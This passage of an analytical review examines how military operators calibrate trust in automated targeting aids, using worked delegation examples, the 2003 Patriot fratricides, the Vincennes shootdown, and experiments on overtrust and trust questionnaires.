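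Suppose, again for illustration, that the software raises an alarm for 95 percent of hostile vehicles and mistakenly for 5 percent of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 vehicles on a quiet road, where 1 in 100 is hostile, and near the front, where half are.

| | Quiet road | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 4,750 |
| Harmless vehicles | 9,900 | 5,000 |
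| False alarms | 495 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 95% |

The software classifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly in both places. An operator who applied the delegation rule to that figure would delegate the decision in both, and on the quiet road she would attack 495 harmless vehicles along with 95 hostile ones. She needs a separate m for flagged and unflagged vehicles. On the quiet road, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged vehicles are hostile, so she can let the software rule vehicles out. About 16 percent of the vehicles it flags there are hostile, so its alarms need a second look.

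*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains why developers and operators can disagree about the same machine. Developers judge it by the share of real threats it detects, while operators judge it by the share of its alarms that are real. In the paper's example, a cargo scanner finds 90 of 100 bombs and flags only 5 percent of harmless items, but 85 percent of its alarms are false because harmless items far outnumber bombs. Operators may ignore the scanner or switch it off. Parasuraman and Riley blame much of this disuse on designers, who often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

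Ignoring the alarms would still be a mistake in the quiet-road example. If the operator treats every flagged vehicle as harmless, she is wrong 16 percent of the time, for an average loss of 16 per vehicle, compared with 12 for sending the scout. With the software, the scout has to look at 590 vehicles instead of 10,000, which is a good reason to keep it even though most of its alarms are false.

The problem remains even with the scout. If he is right 90 percent of the time and his errors are unrelated to the software's, he will confirm about 86 of the 95 hostile vehicles and about 50 of the 495 harmless ones. More than a third of the vehicles flagged by the software and confirmed by the scout are therefore harmless. Cazares proposes sending flagged items to a more accurate and more expensive machine. In her example, this raises the share of correct alarms from 15 to 78 percent but misses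 two more bombs in every hundred.

People's accuracy also depends on what they expect to see. An older analysis by the same institute, IDA, found that the number of targets observers had learned to expect affected their false alarms much more than clutter in the scene did. A scout who learned to expect launchers at the front may mistake other objects for launchers on a quiet road, so his 90 percent accuracy can change, just as the software's 95 percent can.

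Du and colleagues tested whether operators can use these numbers. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a simulated drone swarm level while an imperfect detector searched the drones' photographs for people. To check the photographs themselves, they had to stop watching the steering display. Some students learned the share of threats the detector caught and the share of safe scenes it did not flag. Others learned how often its alarms and its silences were right, which is what an operator needs to know. The less reliable of the two detectors was right 92 percent of the time when it stayed silent. Students who knew this accepted 84 percent of its silences without checking, while those who knew only the detection rates accepted 38 percent. The extra checking made their steering worse without noticeably improving their ability to find threats. The two groups' ratings of trust did not differ significantly,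 so measuring only those ratings would have missed the effect.

Du and colleagues treat 92 percent as the ideal rate of acceptance here, reasoning that a threat is present in 8 of every 100 silences and that those 8 need a check. But the students could not tell which eight. If nothing distinguishes one silence from another, checking is worthwhile either every time or never, so the best acceptance rate is 0 or 100 percent, even for someone whose trust is correctly calibrated at 92 percent.

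### Conditions that nobody has tested

These calculations need a value for m, which nobody has for a new country or a kind of weather that the software has never encountered. Telling an operator to match her trust to an unknown capability may therefore seem empty. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, describes a US military vision in which intelligent machines are more than tools. CSET's summary of the study calls for more research on trust and uncertainty, and for experiments under operational conditions, which suggests that much remained unknown.

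An operator can still make a sensible decision when she is unsure how accurate the software is. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be right 98 percent of the time or 70 percent of the time in the new conditions. Expected loss is linear in accuracy, so for a single decision only her average estimate matters. That average is 84 percent, below the threshold of 88, so she should send the scout. But she should also let the software label the same vehicles without acting on its labels. If it turns out to be right 98 percent of the time, she can delegate and reduce the expected loss per vehicle from 12 to 2. If it is right 70 percent of the time, she keeps using the scout. On average, this reduces the expected loss by 5 per vehicle after the trial, and the trial takes little more work than comparing the software's labels with the scout's reports.

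Calibration in new conditions therefore means trusting the software less than its record elsewhere would justify, and finding out more about how it performs. This works only if someone notices that the conditions are new and if they last long enough for a trial. An infantry company under attack at dawn in an unfamiliar town has no time for a trial, so its commander will be guessing. The rule at least narrows his guess to whether the software is better or worse than 88 percent.

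### An enemy who studies the machine

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately tries to deceive sensors. *Automatic Target Recognition*, an older report by the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, concluded that no single sensor could reliably detect all kinds of target through camouflage and deceptive clutter. Sensors have improved since then, but opponents can study the new ones too. The more a unit relies on its software, the more an enemy gains by finding its weaknesses, so a good record can become less informative about future performance just as people start to act on it.

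Suppose the software has been right 95 percent of the time, making the average loss per vehicle 7 lower than with the scout. Then the enemy learns to drape tarpaulins over its launchers, which cuts the software's accuracy to 60 percent. The average loss per vehicle is now 28 higher than with the scout. If the operator takes 20 vehicles to notice, the extra loss is 560, which cancels the gain from the previous 80 vehicles.

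The usual response is to keep checking, and the example shows why fast detection matters so much, since she would lose only 140 if she noticed after five vehicles. She could send the scout to check a few randomly chosen vehicles, including some that the software had called harmless, so that the enemy could not predict which deceptions would be checked. A commander could also let the permission to delegate lapse after a week unless somebody renews it on fresh evidence. These measures limit how long trust stays wrong after a new trick appears, though they don't make it accurate on the first day. Against a clever opponent, calibration may not be able to do more.

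### Errors that are not equally bad

Two programs can both be right 95 percent of the time even if one errs only by missing launchers and the other only by attacking civilian trucks. The delegation rule assigns the same cost, c, to every wrong label, so an operator whose trust perfectly matched both programs' accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

Suppose missing a launcher does 100 units of harm and attacking a harmless vehicle does 1,000, and let p be the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile. The expected harm is (1 − p) × 1,000 from attacking and p × 100 from holding fire, so attacking is better only when p is greater than 1,000/1,100, or about 91 percent. Near the front, the software's alarms are right 95 percent of the time, which is above this threshold. On the quiet road, they are right 16 percent of the time, which is far below it. Even the vehicles that the scout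 has confirmed fall below the threshold, because only about 63 percent of them are hostile.

So the operator should calibrate her trust to each kind of error separately, and she needs much stronger evidence for some decisions than for others. But the figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. Somebody has to choose it, and a commander who chose 10 instead could use the same formula to justify nearly any attack. Calibration helps people predict what a machine will do, but better predictions cannot answer the moral question of whether anyone may assign a numerical value to a civilian's life, or leave the decision to kill to a machine that meets the resulting threshold.

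### The cost of watching

The examples have mostly had the operator choose between the software and the scout. In practice she often delegates and then watches, which takes attention she could spend on something else. If she has to examine every label to know how far to trust it, she might as well have done the work herself.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled this choice mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Checking harder finds more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes whatever she finds wrong. Huang and colleagues proved that a tiny difference in the worker's skill at checking, or in the AI's accuracy, can switch her best choice from careful supervision to none, even if she has no bias or overconfidence.

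A version of the drone example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the operator incurs a penalty of 3 for each label she checks, catches three quarters of the software's errors, and sends every vehicle with a suspect label to the scout.

| Software's accuracy | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Her choice | Wrong labels that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
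| 95% | 4.7 | 5.0 | Check | 1.6% |
| 96% | 4.4 | 4.0 | Don't check | 4.0% |

When the software improves by one percentage point, the operator reasonably stops checking its labels, and the number of wrong labels more than doubles. Her expected loss still falls, because she saves 3 per label by not checking. But if her commander counts each wrong label as a loss of 200, rather than the 100 she assigns it, his expected loss rises from 6.3 to 8. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, in which better AI made some workers less valuable to the institutions that employed them.

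The calculation should therefore include the operator's attention, along with delay and danger. The operator in the table knows exactly how accurate the software is at every step, yet the problem still arises. The commander could require her to keep checking, but then he has to give her time to do so, perhaps by assigning her fewer drones. If he orders the checks and leaves her with twelve screens, he is doing what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

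## Misplaced trust in combat and in experiments

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system worked under conditions similar to those of the imaginary operator who stopped checking her labels. The Army had trained them to trust their software, real targets were rare, and many friendly aircraft were flying. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft. Investigators could reconstruct much of what the crews did, but they could not compare them with more sceptical crews in the same situation. Psychologists can make that kind of comparison in a laboratory or an online survey, although participants' mistakes there don't kill anyone. In their experiments, some people have followed a machine's bad advice most of the time, while others have rarely done so.

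### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a crew in a control station can launch interceptors. The system fires only if a person authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system, much of it as an Army psychologist. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people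 to take part in every step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no accidents, and the Army was very pleased with Patriot. After the war, it cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that using the automatic mode this way would lead to trouble, but his warning had no effect.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed how Patriot performed in 2003. It did well at its job of stopping ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. This is the problem of rare targets on a much larger scale. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets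 in addition to the nine real ones.

The first aircraft that Patriot shot down was a British Tornado jet with a crew of two. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and Patriot crews had permission to fire at those in self-defence. Other safeguards were weak. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems also shared little information. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes poor.

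After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this arrangement led to the loss of a US Navy F-18:

1. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare for an attack.
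3. The batteries below him were still in automatic mode. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. The first launcher to become ready fired immediately.
5. As the interceptor neared its destination, it switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile. There was no ballistic missile, but the F-18 was nearby, and the interceptor hit it.

The pilot died. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its crew took for an enemy missile site.

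Trust explains part of the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and Hawley says that the crews in both shootdowns did what they had been taught. He blames the Army for trusting Patriot naively and preparing its crews badly. He had predicted the accidents, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but the Board's finding about training supports him. Still, a more sceptical crew would have needed a way to discover that the label was wrong, and the equipment that could have shown this was unreliable. Holding fire out of doubt alone might have let a real anti-radiation missile kill them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

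Trust explains less of the F-18's loss. The commanders had already become warier of Patriot, and according to Breaking Defense, the Army had introduced the new measures to put people firmly in control. The tactical director misjudged what his order would do. He could have made the same mistake while completely distrusting Patriot, if he thought a ready launcher would wait for a further command. Overtrust may have played a part earlier, when people accepted the false track as a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight.

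The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then went to the other extreme and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came. If Iraq had fired another salvo, there might have been a clear case of disuse in the same month as the misuse.

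Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Few people can stay alert under those conditions, regardless of how much they trust the machine. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew is in no position to overrule it.

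Some researchers find an earlier cause in how the Army bought its software. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses a Patriot failure in the 1991 war, when a computer that had been running for too long lost precision and could not track an incoming missile properly. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The article attributes the failure to the distance between soldiers and software contractors, and applies the same theory to the 2003 shootdowns. This explanation is compatible with overtrust. The crews trusted a system whose displays and software, the Defense Science Board found, suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

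Trust can also depend on policy. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships. It argues that an organisation's training, doctrine and certification can build in automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice or alerts, and that two services may therefore use similar technology very differently. The Navy also had an accident, and researchers have drawn opposite lessons from it.

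### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used the Aegis system to track aircraft and control its missiles. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the disaster as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the advice is better. It says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says instead that Aegis misidentified the plane as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to question it.

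Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing at low speed inside a civilian flight corridor, but the crew believed it was descending at a fighter's speed, perhaps to attack. Because of these errors, Captain Will Rogers judged the plane a threat and ordered two missiles launched.

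The crew also got the plane's radio identification wrong. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* compares the ship's data tapes with what people on board reported. The tapes show the plane taking off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 a.m. and climbing steadily on a fairly constant course, sending a "Mode III" signal throughout. Members of the crew, however, reported a "Mode II" signal with a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another American warship, USS Sides, had data that agreed with the tapes, and its crew identified the plane as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

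The investigation therefore supports Kahn and colleagues' view that the machine's data were right and the people were wrong, but not the claim that the crew rejected a correct identification. In the newspaper's account, the correct output was the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, and somebody still had to work out from these what the plane was. Even the Mode III signal did not establish what it was, because military aircraft use that mode too. Rejecting advice means noticing it and deciding against it, but a crew member who misreads a climbing plane as a descending one may trust the display completely.

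The Stanley Center's version fits the investigation less well. Shortly before the report's release, the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* cited a Pentagon official who said that Aegis had functioned well and that human error was mainly responsible. The Pentagon had reasons to defend an expensive weapon, but the data from the Sides make it hard to argue that Aegis had simply tracked the plane wrongly. The Stanley Center's point about the complicated user interface is easier to defend, because a system can record the right altitude and still display it in a way that people misread under stress.

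Trust in a machine therefore explains little of what happened on the Vincennes. Trust in people may explain more, because the captain acted on what his crew told him about the plane, and some of it was false. The disaster is still relevant to unmanned systems, because a commander who receives a drone's data through two or three other people can be misled even if the drone is accurate and everyone trusts it to the right degree.

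### A robot that guessed

Overtrust is easier to measure when researchers know that the adviser is worthless. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 students make simulated drone-strike decisions with a humanoid robot as their partner. The robot told the students that it could process this kind of image but might make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. In fact, it could not process images, and it agreed or disagreed with the students at random.

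Each student completed 12 trials. In each one, she saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol. The student said whether it had shown enemies or civilians and how confident she was. The robot gave its opinion, and she answered again. She then either fired a missile or withdrew. Nobody told her whether she had been right. The researchers had shown the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing was not a safe choice.

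When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications. They also reversed 61.9 percent of their decisions to kill, which includes cases where they spared people they had first identified as enemies. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, barely better than chance.

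With only two possible answers, the robot's objection is right only when the person was wrong. The students' first answers were right about 72 percent of the time, so about 28 percent of the robot's random objections would have been correct. The students would have done best to ignore it, but they could hardly have known this. A robot as accurate as the students, with unrelated errors, would have disagreed with them on 2 × .72 × .28, or 40 percent, of the trials, which is about five out of 12. The random robot disagreed on six. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from the amount of disagreement that the robot was faulty, but a difference of one trial is very weak evidence.

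Given what the students believed, following the robot was often reasonable. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at the start (49 out of 100, on average) than those who kept them (66). Students who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to follow it. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's ability based on little more than how it introduced itself. An operator with a new targeting aid could be in the same position if she knows only what the manufacturer's briefing told her.

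The students' confidence hardly rose after they gave in to the robot, but they still went on to decide whether to kill people. They were less willing to reverse an answer if they had first identified the people as civilians. This suggests that they took the simulation seriously, and that it may be harder for a machine to talk someone into an attack than out of one.

The robot, 1.75 metres tall, stood in the room in half the sessions and appeared as a projection in the rest. This made no difference to how often students followed it. The second experiment tested the effects of humanlike appearance and behaviour with 423 Americans online. One group worked with the same humanoid on a screen. Another worked with a machine that spoke in the same way but had cameras and no face, and a third worked with that machine giving its verdicts in a text box.

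| Robot in the second experiment | Identifications reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that talked | 67.9% |
| Machine that talked | 68.9% |
| Machine with a text box | 65.1% |

The two talking robots were slightly more persuasive, whether or not they had a face. But even the text box persuaded people in about two-thirds of cases, so a plain design would not have solved the problem. Across all three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent when the robot disagreed, which is worse than chance. Participants also rated the robot's ability at the task above their own, at 3.8 versus 2.9 out of 5.

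Holbrook and colleagues wanted the task to pose an uncertain decision that felt grave. They did not intend it to model real targeting, and they say it does not resemble military procedures. A real operator can usually look at the image again, ask a colleague or wait, but these participants had to rely on their memory of what they had seen for less than a second. The experiments show how people treat a confident machine when they can't check it, but they provide little basis for estimating how often a trained drone crew would follow a wrong label.

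### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which participants could sometimes check the advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants decided from features such as tail shape whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

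In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict its accuracy.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the round was harder or the adviser was supposedly well tested. They were most willing to follow a well-tested human, but they preferred the AI if testing was incomplete. When the adviser was an AI, participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every practice round right. This agrees with earlier findings that people rely less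 on a machine when they are confident in themselves.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching to match the AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with more, and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, novices avoid AI, beginners rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

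The curve is least certain at its right-hand end, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A low switching rate also doesn't prove good judgement, since a person who ignores all advice has the lowest rate possible. The paper's appendix provides some better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice, with accuracy rising from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

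Most participants also could not do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. But an army presumably would not assign the job to people who perform at chance. Someone who is guessing does about as well whether or not she follows an adviser that is also right half the time.

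### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were less easily misled, but the paper reports its results in several ways that are easy to confuse.

| Result | Young public | Cadets |
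|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, in the descriptive tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, in the comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with an AI | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easy rounds with an AI | 45.1% | 44.4% |

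The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice differ because the lower pair includes rounds in which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher pair leaves those rounds out and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Since about half of the advice was wrong, leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rates. The higher pair is more useful because an army needs to know how often people will be misled when a machine makes a mistake.

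Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates, the second about half the first, and do not explain why. The first set leaves out the rounds without advice, but counting those rounds as unchanged answers would lower its 23 percent only to about 20, which is too little to explain the difference. The second set may count only some kinds of switch. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

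The second set is the only one that shows how cadets responded to the adviser's description. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when its testing was described as incomplete. The young public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take these results as a sign of calibrated trust. Paying attention to testing was sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. The cadets matched their trust to a description, and the result would be less reassuring if a manufacturer had written that description.

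The figures for algorithm aversion are more misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted a case whenever the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer. This seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to switch, because the paper analyses 1,592 rounds, close to the total expected if none were left out. With 702 participants, five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, that total would be 1,560. So the 45 percent is not the rate at which people rejected correct advice.

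A rough calculation gives an estimate of that rate. Suppose each group had 100 rounds in which the AI was right, and that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice. The cadets would already have been right in 77 of those rounds and the public in 52, leaving 23 and 48 mistakes for the AI to correct. If the AI was right in half of all rounds, an aversion rate of 45 percent of all rounds is about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice, so each group accepted a correction in about ten of its 100. The cadets would therefore have rejected a little over half of the corrections they needed, and the public about four-fifths. The real figures could be quite different, since practice had no time limit and the AI may not have been right in exactly half the rounds. But the paper's conclusion that the two groups were equally averse does not follow from its data, because the cadets may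 have been better at accepting right advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice.

The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. A person who can see that the tail is the wrong shape doesn't need well-calibrated trust in AI to ignore a bad suggestion. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets were still much less likely to follow wrong advice. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the effect of skill.

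The public also took its survey in 2022, while the cadets took theirs in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed much, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with it came from those extra years. By their own theory, familiarity affects how much people rely on AI. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Women made up 28 percent of the cadets and 57 percent of the public. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did earned a little course credit.

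Military education might still have made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. Cadets learn about AI and expect to use it in combat. They were also more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people, though they scored slightly higher on a general measure of trust in AI. To separate the effect of education from the effects of skill and test date, researchers could train new and graduating cadets to the same standard of aircraft recognition, then test both groups in the same month.

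### Air controllers who wanted a pilot aboard

Schneider and Macdonald found that air-strike controllers preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire. This preference is the clearest military example of possible undertrust. Lushenko lists a 2019 version of this research as one of only a few studies of soldiers' attitudes to drones.

A preference for crewed aircraft is undertrust only if the drone would have done the job as well. Suppose a drone is circling above a platoon under attack, and the nearest crewed jet is 15 minutes away. If both would hit the right target equally often, a controller who waits for the jet exposes the platoon to 15 minutes of fire without any benefit. If the jet carries a more suitable weapon, or its pilot can see the fighting better, the controller may be right to prefer it. Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases by surveying preferences. They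 would need to compare how drones and crewed aircraft had performed in similar attacks.

It is also unclear what the controllers distrusted. The large American drones of that period were flown by human pilots on the ground. A controller might have worried about the radio link, or thought that a pilot who was also in danger would try harder. Neither worry is about letting software choose a target. The survey therefore can't be compared directly with the experiments in which people decided whether to believe an AI adviser's judgement.

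### Why the findings point in different directions

The experiments' results differ partly because the researchers calculated their rates differently. Holbrook and colleagues reported how often people changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn reported how often people changed their minds across all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed and there was usually no reason to change. Their adviser would have disagreed about half the time, whatever the participant's skill, because there were two possible answers and the advice was randomly right or wrong. Doubling their rates therefore gives a fairer comparison.

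| Participants | Answers changed when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|
| Students with a humanoid robot | 58% |
| Americans online, with three kinds of robot | 67% |
| Public in nine countries | At most about 46% |
| West Point cadets | At most about 28% |

The last two figures are upper limits, because some people may have changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed. Much of the remaining gap probably depends on whether people could check the adviser's answer. In the drone experiments, the symbols had disappeared from the photographs by the time the robot spoke. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could still see enough to work out the right answer. The talking robots also kept arguing when someone disagreed, and repeated their objection just before the decision to fire. The cadets were good at their task, whereas the students in the drone experiment began with little confidence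 in their answers.

If this is right, we cannot assume that the cadets' results apply to combat. A cadet who rejects wrong advice about a visible tail might accept it if smoke hid the aircraft, or if she had ten screens to watch. The Patriot crews, who were also soldiers, had little means of checking the label they were given. Months of training had also taught them that the system was usually right, and no experiment included such training. A low error rate in a 12-minute survey is weak evidence of how people behave after weeks in which nothing has gone wrong.

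The trust people report in machines may also differ from how they act when using them. The senior officers in Lushenko's survey reported the least trust in fully autonomous systems, but they were rating descriptions at a desk. An officer can sincerely prefer human control and still accept a computer's label when a missile may be 30 seconds away. Someone who trusts AI in general can also refuse to use a particular drone because it lost its link last week.

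Finally, overtrust is easier to find than undertrust. Accident researchers start with things that went wrong, as *Meaning-less Human Control* does in covering Flight 655, two airliners shot down in 2014 and 2020, and the Patriot incidents. An attack on the wrong aircraft leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry. But if a controller turns down a capable drone and a soldier dies while waiting for a jet, investigators will probably attribute his death to the enemy rather than to undertrust.

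## How trust is measured

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. When an air controller turns down a drone and waits for a jet, the radio log records her decision but not whether distrust played a part. Researchers therefore ask people about their trust, watch how they use a machine, or record signals from their bodies. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogued about thirty such measures. The most common was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Results from these scales are hard to compare across studies.

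### Questionnaires

The most widely used published questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which also appeared as a journal article in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers subtract each distrust rating from 8, then average all 12 numbers to get a single score.

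Averaging trust ratings with reversed distrust ratings treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but some later research suggests that people can hold both at once. Suppose a technician has great confidence in her robot's arm and deep suspicion of its navigation, so she rates all seven trust statements and all five distrust statements at 6. Reversing her distrust ratings turns each 6 into a 2, so her overall score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or 4.3. A colleague with no opinion, who answers 4 throughout, scores 4.0. Separate scores would distinguish them, because the technician would score 6 for both trust and distrust and the colleague would score 4 for both.

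The scale has other weaknesses. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they tested the statements. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, examines whether the scale biases answers, and Kohn and colleagues report that it biases them towards the positive. An army that used the scale to decide whether a unit was ready for a new robot might overestimate the unit's trust.

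Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for "human-robot interaction") has 40 items, or 14 in a shorter version. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable or malfunction. Researchers subtract the answers to negative items from 100, then average all the answers, so a robot that someone expects to be dependable 80 percent of the time and to malfunction 10 percent of the time would score 85 on those two items. These percentages may not be comparable with the robot's record, because someone who calls a robot dependable 80 percent of the time is not necessarily predicting that it will find 80 percent of mines.

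The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, which Heather Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, has only nine statements, also rated from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as whether the person knows the system's limitations, and five are about performance, such as whether the system works consistently. Researchers can average each group separately. An operator who scores 6 for performance and 2 for understanding thinks her drone works well but has little idea when it might fail, which her commander would want to know before sending her somewhere new.

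Questionnaires interrupt the task or rely on people's memory of it afterwards. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tried to avoid this in a fighter simulator at the aviation company CAE. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, directed four drones against enemy air defences and could tap a trust rating from 1 to 5 on a tablet at any time. A reminder blinked after 45 seconds. Ratings averaged 3.8 on missions where the system's early advice was good and 2.4 where it was bad, so the ratings did respond to the system's performance.

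After each mission, participants also completed a short version of Schaefer's scale. Its scores correlated at 0.48 with how often people followed the advice, while the tablet ratings had no significant relationship with performance. The two measures correlated at 0.59 with each other. Even two questionnaires about trust in the same drones on the same mission may therefore lead to different conclusions.

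### What people do with the machine

Software can record people's behaviour without interrupting them. Suppose a drone's software labels vehicles, and its operator can accept a label, override it, or check the raw video. The simplest measure is the share of labels she accepts, but this includes labels she would have chosen herself. Some researchers therefore ask for the person's own answer first and count only the cases where the machine disagrees, as Holbrook and colleagues did with their random robot.

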